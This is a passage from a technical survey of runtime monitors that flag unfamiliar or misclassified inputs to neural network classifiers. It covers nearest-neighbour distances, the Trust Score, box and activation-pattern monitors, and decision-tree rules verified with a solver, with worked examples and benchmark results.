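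Only rₖ on the right-hand side varies between inputs, so ranking inputs by rₖ is equivalent to ranking them by estimated density. Embeddings of unit length lie on the surface of a sphere, so d is one less than the number of embedding values. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) notes that the radius automatically shrinks where data are dense and grows where they are sparse.

The Mahalanobis distance also ranks by density, but only if each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested their embeddings statistically and rejected that assumption for every class. The two distances differ most clearly in the earlier example of a class with clusters around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), where, without scaling, an unknown input at the class centre is about 5 away from the nearest training examples.

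Sun and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a threshold on rₖ is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is known. The proof assumes that unknown inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions, which may not be true in practice. If unknown inputs fall in the same regions as known ones, no choice of k helps. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses this case.

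### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

On CIFAR-10, the neighbour rule had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 58% for softmax confidence. The ImageNet results were less even:

| Unknown images | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| Scenes (Places) | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Textures | 68.0% | 10.9% |
| Average | 67.0% | 54.7% |

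The better average comes entirely from the textures. On the other three sets together, the neighbour rule did slightly worse than confidence.

Better embeddings improve the results. When Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, the average fell to 38.5%. Many networks lose some useful information just before the embedding, where they average each feature map (a grid of activations) into one number. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) multiplied the neighbour score by a factor computed from the largest activation in each map. This lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 67% to 38%.

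The rule can also withhold correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognise ten types of target in simulated radar images with added noise. They set the threshold to reject 1% of such images and tested four of the networks. With k = 1, the rule rejected 48% to 92% of simulated images without noise, although the networks classified these accurately. It rejected only 16% to 32% of real radar images, on which the networks were less accurate. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the network for which the rule rejected the most images was also the most accurate. The rule rejected every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise. Overall, it detected unfamiliar inputs well but predicted errors poorly.

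### Using the neighbours' labels

An image of a dog that the network mistakes for a cat may lie close to many training images, so its distance to the k-th nearest one looks normal. The labels of those images can still reveal the error.

The simplest such rule measures neighbour agreement, the share of the k nearest examples whose label matches the prediction, and withholds the prediction when agreement is low. For the toy image labelled "cat", agreement is two out of three with k = 3 but zero with k = 1. Other methods combine information from the neighbours with the classifier's output. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) fits a model to both. NNGuide, a comparison method in *MahaVar*, multiplies a confidence score by the input's average similarity to its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours that the network classified with higher confidence.

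#### The Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare two distances instead of counting labels:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

The Trust Score divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, measuring each distance to the class's closest stored example. If these distances are 4 and 2, the score is 4/2 = 2, which supports the prediction. If they are 1.5 and 3, the score is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. The toy image scores 0.29/0.31, or about 0.9, so a threshold of 1 would reject it, although two of its three nearest neighbours are cats.

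The ratio depends only on the relative distances to the two classes. Distances of 400 and 200 also give a score of 2, so an unknown input far from all the training data can pass. A designer who expects such inputs also needs a limit on the distance itself.

Before computing the score, Jiang and colleagues remove a chosen fraction of the examples in each class, taking those farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in that class. They prove that, given enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means that it disagrees. The best possible classifier picks the most probable class for each input, but it still makes mistakes where classes overlap, so a prediction with a high score can still be wrong.

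In experiments on five datasets with few input features, the Trust Score identified errors better than the classifier's confidence did. The advantage shrank as a network's accuracy rose. On image networks, the Trust Score did little or no better than confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative.

#### Searching only the predicted class

A third way to use labels is to look for neighbours only within the predicted class. Shin and Kim do this in the method that detected misclassified inputs slightly better than confidence did. They remove the main directions of variation from the embedding, then measure the input's distance to the 100th-nearest training image among those of the predicted class that the network classified correctly. They chose neighbours over a Gaussian model because the remaining variation was close to Gaussian in some networks but had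 many extreme values in others.

To combine this distance with confidence, they convert each into the share of correctly classified validation images that look at least as unusual. Calling these shares s_d for distance and s_c for confidence, the combined score is

S = w · ln s_c + (1 − w) · ln s_d

where they choose the weight w on validation images. Across 385 combinations of network and changed test images, the combined score matched or beat confidence alone in 379 by AUROC, and the largest loss was 0.02 percentage points.

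Instead of rejecting an image with an unusual distance, a system can also alter the image and try again. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, rotate an image until its embedding lies closer to the training data, and classify it again. On pictures of rotated objects, using distances within the predicted class raised one network's accuracy from 48% to 61%. A low distance does not guarantee the right orientation, and rotating an image that was already upright can cause an error, so they add a threshold below which the image stays as it is.

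### Showing the neighbours to a reviewer

Each stored embedding belongs to a real training example, so a system can show a reviewer the examples behind a rejection. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) demonstrate this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, using a network trained only on the MNIST handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on 6 to 9. The network labelled one 8 as a "3", although the image's embedding was closer to training images of 2s than to any 3.

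The display shows the nearest images from the predicted class, in this case the 3s that most resemble the input, and the nearest images from each of the other classes, sorted by distance. If the images from another class match the input well, the network has probably confused two known classes, and the reviewer can correct the label. If nothing matches, the input is probably of an unknown kind. A reviewer who looked only at the distances might change the "3" to a "2", which would also be wrong, but a reviewer who looks at the images can see that neither label fits.

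The detector in this experiment uses a related score. It estimates how far an embedding would have to move to reach each of the other classes, averages these distances, and divides by the embedding's distance from the mean of the training data. A low score suggests an unknown input, because such inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. On the unseen digits, the score had an AUROC of 89.2% and an FPR95 of 44.3%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs would also accept nearly half of the unseen digits. A reviewer who sees only rejected inputs would miss them. Stoica and colleagues did not test whether the display improves people's decisions and name user studies as future work.

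### Retrieving captions to check a vision-language model

Stored examples can also help when a model's answer is free text. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can describe a photograph in a sentence, so there is no fixed list of classes to compare. One way to check a caption is to use a second model, trained to give matching images and texts similar embeddings, and reject the caption if its embedding is too far from the image's. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, found this similarity unreliable, because it varies considerably even among correct pairs and some classes vary more than others. Their method adds a memory of image–caption pairs:

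1. Retrieve the 15 pairs closest to the new image.
2. Average the embeddings of their captions, giving closer pairs more weight. The average serves as an estimate of what a correct caption's embedding should be.
3. Measure the cosine similarity s between this average and the embedding of the model's caption.
4. Do the same for altered captions, made by replacing the nouns, and compare the results with a softmax.

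Averaging makes the score more stable because the quirks of individual captions partly cancel out. Step 4 makes scores comparable between images because a caption must now fit better than similar but wrong alternatives. In classification, the alternatives are the other class names.

Sarkar and colleagues measured selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. For captions, an error means too little similarity to a reference caption.

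| Task | Average selective risk without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Captions for everyday photographs (COCO) | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| Naming pet breeds | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Naming flowers | 7.4% | 6.3% |
| Naming human actions | 11.3% | 8.8% |

Using one retrieved pair instead of 15 raised the risk on COCO to 15.3%, which is worse than having no memory at all.

The memory's contents matter just as much. The results above used a memory of about 15 million general image–caption pairs. When the memory contained only flowers, the risk for pet breeds rose to 22.8%. On chest X-rays, the general memory lowered the risk only from 26.4% to 25.2%, while a memory of X-rays lowered it to 13.7%. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that finding a suitable collection for a specialised application may take some trial and error.

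### The cost of keeping examples

#### Memory and search time

Storing embeddings for ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images takes over 10 gigabytes, at 2,048 values per image and four bytes per value, whereas the class centres and a shared covariance matrix take about 25 megabytes. At Sarkar and colleagues' figure of 2.3 kilobytes per example, the 15 million pairs in the captioning memory would take about 34 gigabytes. Computing their embeddings at 10 milliseconds each would take nearly two days on one graphics card, but this only has to be done once.

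Searching is fairly fast with specialised software. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, classifying an image took 7.0 milliseconds without the neighbour search and 10.3 with it. When they kept only a random 1% of the training images, the search added no measurable delay and the average FPR95 was almost unchanged, at 54.3%. They also reduced k from 1,000 to 10, which keeps the ratio k/n in the density formula the same. In Sarkar and colleagues' classification tasks, retrieval added less than a millisecond. The time to check a caption rose from 14 milliseconds to 58 when the alternatives came from a small language model, and to 18 when they came from fixed rules.

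#### Mislabelled examples

The k-th distance does not use labels, so wrong labels do not affect it. The Trust Score is more sensitive because one example can determine each distance. Suppose the network correctly classifies an image as a cat, and the image is 2 away from the nearest stored cat and 4 away from the nearest stored dog. If a stored cat photograph mislabelled "dog" is only 1 away, the score falls from 2 to 0.5, and the rule rejects a correct prediction. Removing isolated examples helps because the mislabelled cat probably lies far from the real dogs. Jiang and colleagues skipped this step on their larger image datasets to save time.

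Neighbours can also help to find mislabelled examples. In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026), a neighbour-based suspicion score detected randomly assigned wrong labels with an AUROC of 99%. Confusions between similar classes are likely to be harder to find, because the mislabelled example then lies near examples of both classes.

#### Thinly sampled classes

A class with few training examples has larger gaps between them, so its correctly classified inputs tend to be farther from their k-th nearest neighbours. If a class has a hundredth as many examples as another, spread over an equally large region that varies in ten independent directions, the density formula gives k-th distances about 100^(1/10), or 1.6, times as large. A single threshold for all classes therefore rejects a larger share of the rare class's correct predictions. The problem is worse when a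 class has fewer than k examples, because the k-th neighbour must then come from another class.

The local outlier factor, an older method, accounts for uneven density by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. In a test on CIFAR-10, it had an FPR95 of 40%, compared with 11% for the k-th distance on the same embeddings. But CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so we can't tell from this test how the two would compare when some classes are rare. Another option is to set a separate threshold for each class, although a rare class has few examples for setting one.

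## Rejecting activations outside the ranges seen in training

A class centre takes little memory but describes a class crudely, while stored neighbours describe it in detail but can take gigabytes. A compromise is to record only the lowest and highest value that each neuron takes for a class. Together these ranges form a box in the embedding space, and the rule rejects any embedding outside it. Henzinger and colleagues took the idea from program analysis, which uses boxes to summarise the values that a program's variables can take. Their box monitor works as follows:

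1. Collect the embeddings of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar embeddings into clusters.
3. For each cluster, record every neuron's lowest and highest value. These ranges are the cluster's box.
4. Compute the embedding and the predicted class of a new input.
5. Accept the prediction if the embedding lies in at least one box of the predicted class, and withhold it otherwise.

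Step 2 uses k-means, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of k cluster averages. Henzinger and colleagues increase k until one more cluster would reduce the sum of squared distances to those averages by less than a chosen fraction, τ. Storing a box over d neurons takes 2d numbers, no matter how many examples it covers, and checking an embedding against it takes at most 2d comparisons.

### A box around four examples

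In an example from Henzinger and colleagues, one class has four two-dimensional training embeddings: (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). If they form a single cluster, its box spans 0.30 to 0.52 in the first dimension and 0.45 to 0.51 in the second.

Suppose the network assigns two new inputs to this class. The monitor rejects the first, with embedding (0.54, 0.48), because 0.54 is above 0.52. It accepts the second, with embedding (0.52, 0.45), because both values are in range, although this point is a corner of the box where no training example lies. The rejected embedding is 0.02 from the nearest training example and the accepted one is 0.03 away, so a nearest-neighbour rule would favour the rejected one.

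Widening the box makes the monitor accept more embeddings. The box is centred at (0.41, 0.48) and extends 0.11 to either side in the first direction. The rejected embedding is 0.13 from the centre in that direction, so the box must be scaled by 0.13/0.11, an increase of about 18%, to include it. The other sides grow too, which adds more empty space at the corners.

Empty corners matter more in wide layers. If a box for d neurons has sides of equal length, its corners are √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, or about 23 times as far with 512 neurons. An embedding can therefore be far from every training example even though each neuron is within its range. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) deals with these corners specifically.

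### What the monitor guarantees

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions. The first is that the monitor always accepts the prediction for an input used to build it, because each box encloses all the embeddings in its cluster.

The other proposition applies only to boxes that have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class. Convergence is a strong assumption because the boxes would have to cover all future inputs that the network classifies correctly, and no finite test can confirm this. Even with converged boxes, an accepted prediction may be wrong, because a misclassified or unknown input can also fall inside a box.

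Boxes can also make it easier to prove that a network is safe. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes how a verification program searches a box for embeddings that the remaining layers would turn into an unsafe output. If the box contains none, every input the monitor accepts leads to a safe output. The program does not have to analyse the earlier layers or all possible images. But the engineers must define "unsafe" in terms of the output alone, so the proof does not show that a label is correct.

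### On/off patterns

An earlier method, from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), records only whether each neuron in a ReLU layer is above zero, so (0.7, 0, 2.1) becomes the pattern 101. These patterns contain less information about each neuron than a range does, but more about which neurons are active together. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. It accepts a prediction if the new pattern differs from at least one stored pattern of the predicted class in at most γ neurons.

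Suppose two neurons are each active for some images of a class but never for the same image. The stored patterns are 10 and 01, so with γ = 0 the pattern monitor rejects an input that activates both. A single box accepts it if each value is in range. However, a box detects an activation a hundred times larger than any in training, which the pattern monitor misses because the on/off pattern is unchanged.

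Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one neuron at a time and merges identical branches. Checking a pattern is fast, but the diagram can become very large, which limits it to around 200 neurons in practice. For wider layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the class score. A decision tree can instead learn which on/off conditions to use.

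They tested the method on MNIST digits and on stop signs from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table converts their percentages into counts. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a test set of only 240 images.

| Test | Neurons allowed to differ (γ) | Rejected | Errors among them | Correct lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 images | 0 | 766 | 82 | 8.3 |
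| | 1 | 201 | 44 | 3.6 |
| | 2 | 60 | 19 | 2.2 |
| Stop signs, 240 images | 0 | 79 | 8 | 8.9 |
| | 1 | 36 | 7 | 4.1 |
| | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1.4 |
| | 3 | 11 | 6 | 0.8 |

The digit network made 119 errors. With γ = 0, the monitor caught 69% of them but also rejected 684 correct predictions. With γ = 2, it rejected only 41 correct predictions but missed 100 of the errors. The stop-sign results look better, but they are based on six to eight detected errors.

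Henzinger and colleagues compared the time and memory the two methods needed on MNIST. Checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. Creating the boxes took 8 seconds, plus 159 seconds for clustering, while creating the pattern monitor took 48 seconds. The methods differed more in memory use. The pattern monitor's decision diagram for a layer of 84 neurons needed more than the 8 gigabytes available, whereas a box for the same layer takes 168 numbers.

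This limit comes from the decision diagram, not the patterns themselves. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later method that stores the patterns in an ordinary array and compares them in parallel on a graphics card.

### Tests on four image datasets

Henzinger and colleagues tested boxes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They trained each network on only some of the classes and treated the others as unknown, varying the number of known classes starting at two. A rejection counted as correct whenever the network's label was wrong, so the results combine inputs from unknown classes with inputs from known classes that the network misclassified.

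Rejecting inputs with softmax confidence below 0.9 or 0.99 worked poorly when the network was trained on few classes. Combining the boxes with a confidence threshold did not clearly improve the results. GTSRB had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover images of known classes well, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and widened the boxes by 10%. On MNIST with five known classes, widening the boxes by 9% removed all false rejections.

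To imitate converged boxes, they also added the known classes' test images to the boxes. False rejections then disappeared, as the first proposition guarantees. More informatively, the monitor still caught nearly as many wrong predictions, so few additional errors fell inside the larger boxes.

#### Several layers

A monitor can also have boxes in several layers and accept an input only if it passes in every layer. On MNIST, this mainly added correct rejections. The last hidden layer was enough on its own when the network had been trained on most of the digits, but when it had been trained on only a few, combining layers worked better than any single layer.

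The best single layer to monitor depends on the data. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) got the best results from the output layer on MNIST but usually from the fourth-to-last layer on Fashion-MNIST. They found no general rule for predicting which layer will work best. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies a box monitor to the class scores of a vision system for landing aircraft.

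#### Balls and octagons

Henzinger and colleagues also tried two other shapes. One was a ball, which they found too coarse to be effective. Like Euclidean distance, a ball treats all directions alike. In the example with four embeddings, a ball around the box's centre needs a radius of 0.114 to cover them all, so it accepts second values from 0.37 to 0.59, although those of the examples range only from 0.45 to 0.51.

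An octagon is a box with additional limits on the sum and difference of each pair of values. In the same example, the first value minus the second is at most 0.04 for the training embeddings but 0.07 at the corner (0.52, 0.45), so an octagon rejects the corner. However, the number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons. On MNIST, boxes in four layers caught more errors than octagons in one layer, with fewer false rejections, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Because the boxes covered more layers, this does not show that boxes work better than octagons within the same layer.

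#### An independent test

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) got much worse results with *Monitizer*, a tool for tuning and comparing monitors. On an MNIST network, their box monitor rejected 9% of known digits but none of the CIFAR-10 photographs and only 1% of Japanese characters. Rejecting 9% of all inputs at random would have caught more unknown images. A monitor based on Gaussian ranges rejected 99% of the photographs and 91% of the characters, but also 29% of the known digits.

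Tuning may explain part of the failure. Azeem and colleagues chose the settings by random search, aiming to detect photographs while accepting at least 70% of known digits. The box monitor could have been much stricter and still met that requirement. When they tuned for Japanese characters instead, the box monitor did better than the other three monitors on noisy and most distorted digits. On a CIFAR-10 network it ran out of memory, although the method should need little memory in principle.

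### Why wide layers cause false rejections

The monitor rejects an embedding if even one neuron is out of range. If each of m neurons independently leaves its range with probability p on known inputs, the share of false rejections is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.1% and m = 100, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

The probability p that a new input's value for a neuron falls outside the box's range depends on the number of examples in the box. If the box covers n examples and the new input comes from the same distribution, each of the neuron's n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, and likewise the lowest. Ignoring ties, p is therefore 2/(n + 1), which is about 0.1% for 2,000 examples and 1% for 200.

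| Neurons | False rejections, 2,000 examples per box | False rejections, 200 examples per box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 512 | 40% | 99% |

Splitting a class of 2,000 examples into ten clusters removes empty space but leaves an average of 200 examples per box, which moves the monitor from the table's middle column to its right-hand one. Real monitors should have lower false rejection rates than those in the table, because an embedding that falls outside one box may land in another box of the same class. Neurons also tend to vary together. If all 100 neurons left their ranges on the same inputs, the false rejection rate would be 0.1%.

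### Splitting and loosening the boxes

#### Boxes for wrong predictions

Wu and colleagues add boxes for training examples that the network misclassified. Their monitor accepts an input that lies only in boxes for correct predictions, returns "uncertain" if the input lies in both kinds of box, and rejects all other inputs.

In one example, the correct predictions for a class form two clusters, one with both embedding values below 0.23 and the other with both above 0.6. The wrong predictions lie between them, with values from 0.28 to 0.39. A single box around all the correct predictions contains the entire box around the wrong ones, so the monitor can only label those inputs uncertain. If each cluster has its own box, the monitor rejects those inputs.

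To judge how finely to split a class, Wu and colleagues divide the original box into a grid and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In an example with five points, two smaller boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, so splitting removes 72% of the area. On MNIST, with clothing pictures as unknown inputs, the monitor made few false rejections but accepted many clothing pictures. Smaller clusters reduced the number of clothing pictures accepted for some digits but made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. A class can also be split too finely, because the box around a cluster with one example contains only a single point.

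#### Gaussian ranges and a tolerance for violations

A neuron's lowest and highest activations in training depend on the most extreme training examples. Hashemi and colleagues, whose method the 2023 tutorial describes, instead set each neuron's range to its mean plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations. Their monitor rejects an input only if more than a fixed number of neurons are outside their ranges.

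This tolerance greatly reduces the number of known inputs the monitor rejects. A Gaussian value lies more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. With 100 independent neurons, the monitor would reject 24% of known inputs if it allowed no violations, but only 0.3% if it allowed two. The tutorial warns against assuming that neuron values are Gaussian and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The inequality guarantees only that at most 11% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a designer who relies on it needs much wider ranges.

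#### Choosing how much to widen

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) widens the ranges according to how far a small, bounded disturbance could move each neuron's value, so the monitor does not reject an input merely because it differs slightly from a training example. It also links boxes to on/off patterns by using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the value falls in.

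*LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses boxes to monitor questions put to a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of the whole model. It widens each side of a box by a multiple of the standard deviation in that direction, increasing the multiple until the monitor accepts 95% of the known questions in a calibration set.

### From a yes-or-no test to a score

An ordinary box monitor only accepts or rejects, so Azeem and colleagues could not compute an AUROC for it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns the test into a score in two ways. One counts the neurons that are out of range, and the other adds up how far outside they are. For the embedding (0.54, 0.48) in the first example, the count is 1 and the total distance is 0.02. For (5, 0.48), the count is still 1, but the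 distance is 4.48. If a class has several boxes, the score is the lowest value among them.

The predicted class may be a poor choice when the network is unsure, so Yahiaoui and colleagues also average the scores of all classes, weighting each score by its class's softmax probability. If the network gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and their scores are 2 and 10 respectively, the combined score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2.

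They also include ranges from earlier convolutional layers. Each channel of such a layer produces a grid of values, which they summarise by its minimum, maximum and share of values above zero. They cluster the training images by these shares, using a method that favours compact groups and worked better than k-means.

The table shows the FPR95 of the counting score and other rules on convolutional networks. The "near" unknown images resemble the known ones, while the "far" ones include textures and, for CIFAR, digits and house numbers.

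| Known images | Unknown images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | Boxes, predicted class | Boxes, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | far | 31.7% | 32.2% | 24.3% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 48.2% | 49.9% | 34.0% | 34.2% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 58.7% | 72.3% | 53.7% | 41.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 54.8% | 83.5% | 61.2% | 60.7% | 58.2% |
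| ImageNet | far | 51.5% | 62.9% | 34.1% | 34.8% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | near | 65.7% | 85.5% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 66.2% |

Boxes were clearly better than the other three rules on far images, although on ImageNet they needed the average over all classes. On near images, they only matched nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they accepted slightly more unknown images than softmax confidence did. With two vision transformers, however, boxes beat the best competing methods on near images, with AUROCs of 82% and 83% compared with 80% and 79%. None of these tests measured how well boxes detect misclassified images from known classes.

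Part of this pattern comes from the earlier layers. On CIFAR-100, using them alongside the last embedding raised the AUROC on far images from 83.5% to 88.0% but lowered it on near images from 79.6% to 77.5%. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute this to earlier layers responding to simple features, such as edges and textures. Near images share these features with the known images, so the additional ranges add mostly noise.

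Scores of this kind need more memory than one box per class, but much less than a full nearest-neighbour search. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters in a class to the square root of its number of training images. For ImageNet, this gives roughly 36 boxes per class, or about 72,000 vectors of lower and upper limits for the last embedding alone. A nearest-neighbour search would store 1.3 million embeddings.

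## Decision-tree rules that predict correct and incorrect outputs

A box monitor checks every neuron in a layer and usually learns only from inputs that the network classified correctly. A decision tree can instead pick out the few neurons that best separate right answers from wrong ones, because its training data include both. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool of the same name that builds such rules:

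1. Run labelled examples through the trained network and record the neuron values at an inner layer, usually a fully connected layer near the output.
2. Mark each example "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether the network's label was right.
3. Train a decision tree to predict these marks from the neuron values.
4. Follow each path from the root of the tree to a leaf. If all the training examples at the leaf have the same mark, the path is pure, and it becomes a rule.
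5. Measure the rule's precision and recall on held-out examples.

A decision tree splits the examples by one condition at a time, such as whether a certain neuron's activation is above 0.7. The learning algorithm chooses each neuron and threshold to make the labels within each of the two resulting groups as uniform as possible, then splits each group again. A rule is the list of conditions along one path through the tree, and its support is the number of training examples that meet all of them.

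Prophecy can build a separate tree for each of several layers. For a new input, each layer's rules predict "correct" or "incorrect", and Prophecy takes the majority prediction. A tie gives "uncertain", which a cautious system would treat as a rejection.

### A rule from five examples

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with rules that record only whether a neuron is on (above zero) or off. The paper illustrates it with a network small enough to check by hand, which has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes. The first layer computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the tree has to predict whether the network will output class 1.

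| Input | a | b | Network outputs class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The path "a on, b off" leads to two examples, both in class 1, so it becomes a rule. The path "a on, b on" leads to one example of each class, so Prophecy discards it.

The rule comes from only two examples, but it holds for every possible input. If b is zero and a is positive, the two neurons in the next layer take the values 0.5a and 0. The score of class 1 is the first value minus the second, which is 0.5a, and the score of class 2 is the second minus the first, which is −0.5a. Class 1 therefore has the higher score for any positive a. In a larger network, this kind of proof requires a solver.

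### Rules for handwritten digits

The 2025 version of Prophecy also allows conditions on the neuron values themselves. Gopinath and colleagues applied it to an MNIST network that ends in two fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. They labelled each training image with its digit if the network had classified it correctly and with a separate error label if not. The table shows three of the resulting rules.

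| The rule predicts | Layer | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correct "2" | 32 neurons, on/off | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| a correct "5" | 10 neurons, values | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| a misclassification | 32 neurons, values | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 5 made no mistakes on the test images, but it covers only 78% of the correctly labelled fives. A system that relied on it alone would withhold its output for the other 22%. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the other nine. These neurons form the network's last layer, so their values are the class scores, and the rule requires a high score for 5 and low scores for the other digits. It is therefore more like a confidence threshold than a test on an embedding. Gopinath and colleagues themselves warned in 2019 that rules from a layer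 too close to the output can be uninteresting.

The misclassification rule does use an inner layer. Based on its precision and recall, it catches 12 of every 40 errors, misses the other 28, and rejects 3 correct predictions. That is a loss of 0.25 correct predictions per error removed, whereas the on/off patterns of Cheng and colleagues lost at least 2.2 on a different MNIST network.

### What a solver can prove

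A rule that tests well can still have exceptions, so Prophecy can pass it to Marabou, a program that searches for network inputs that meet given constraints. For the digit-5 rule, Prophecy records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and of every neuron in the layer across the training images that satisfy the rule. Then, for each of the other nine digits, Marabou searches within these limits for an image that scores higher for that digit than for 5. Any such image is a counterexample. If Marabou shows that none exists for any digit, the rule holds everywhere within the limits.

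The proof for 5 took 15 seconds. Most of it follows from the rule's thresholds, which put the score for 5 above 2,202.6 and eight of the other scores at or below 1,778.3. Only 9 has a higher limit, 2,664. The rule for 2 was harder to prove because it depends on on/off states in an earlier layer. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

When a proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region. It first fixes the layer's neurons at their values for a single training image, and then fixes the pixels too. The proof then always succeeds, but it covers only that one image, whose label was already known.

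A rule can fit a lot of data and still be hard to prove. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues studied a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions. One tree rule for the output "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 inputs. They proved it only after adding conditions until it fixed the on/off states of 48 of the 50 neurons in one layer.

#### Why the proof covers a bounded region

The digit-5 rule sets no upper limit on the score for 5 and no limits on pixels. The proof, however, covers only the region that Marabou searched, where every pixel and neuron stays within its recorded limits. If a new image of a 5 has a speck of ink where all the covered training images were blank, it may satisfy the rule, but the proof does not apply to it. A system that relies on the proof must therefore also check the recorded limits, which means adding a box monitor over 784 pixels. Checking so many ranges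 can cause false rejections.

#### Why the proven class may be wrong

Marabou compares only the network's scores and does not use the true label in its search. The proof therefore shows that the network labels every image in the region "5", but some of those images may show another digit or no digit at all.

In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues took a handwritten 1 that a neural network had labelled "2" and computed a region around it in which the network gives every image the same label. This guarantee of consistency is sound, but here it means that the network repeats its mistake throughout the region.

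Proving that a label is correct throughout a region requires knowing the right answer for every possible input in it. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem with a network that estimates the noise made by an aerofoil. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.192 of the true value, but they knew the true values only for the recorded examples. They therefore specified a weaker property for the solver to check, namely that the estimates stay within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen in training.

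### Rules that fit the training images by accident

Gopinath and colleagues also tried Prophecy on CLIP, a much larger model from OpenAI that classifies an image by choosing the caption that matches it best. CLIP correctly labelled 98.1% of 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks, leaving 97 errors. For those 97 photographs and 400 correctly labelled ones, they recorded 263,168 activations per image from one of CLIP's middle layers.

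| The rule predicts | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correct label | 100% | 92.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| an error | 100% | 43.8% | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Neither rule did noticeably better than chance. The percentages imply a test set of 149 images, of which the network misclassified 49. The error rule flagged 11 images, and 4 of them were errors. A random selection of 11 would have included between 3 and 4. The rule for correct outputs had a precision of 67.0%, which is no better than accepting every output, because 100 of the 149 were correct.

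The error rule would do even worse in ordinary use, because errors made up a third of the test set but only 1.9% of CLIP's original predictions. If the rule still flagged 7% of correct predictions and 8% of errors, it would reject about 45 correct predictions for each error.

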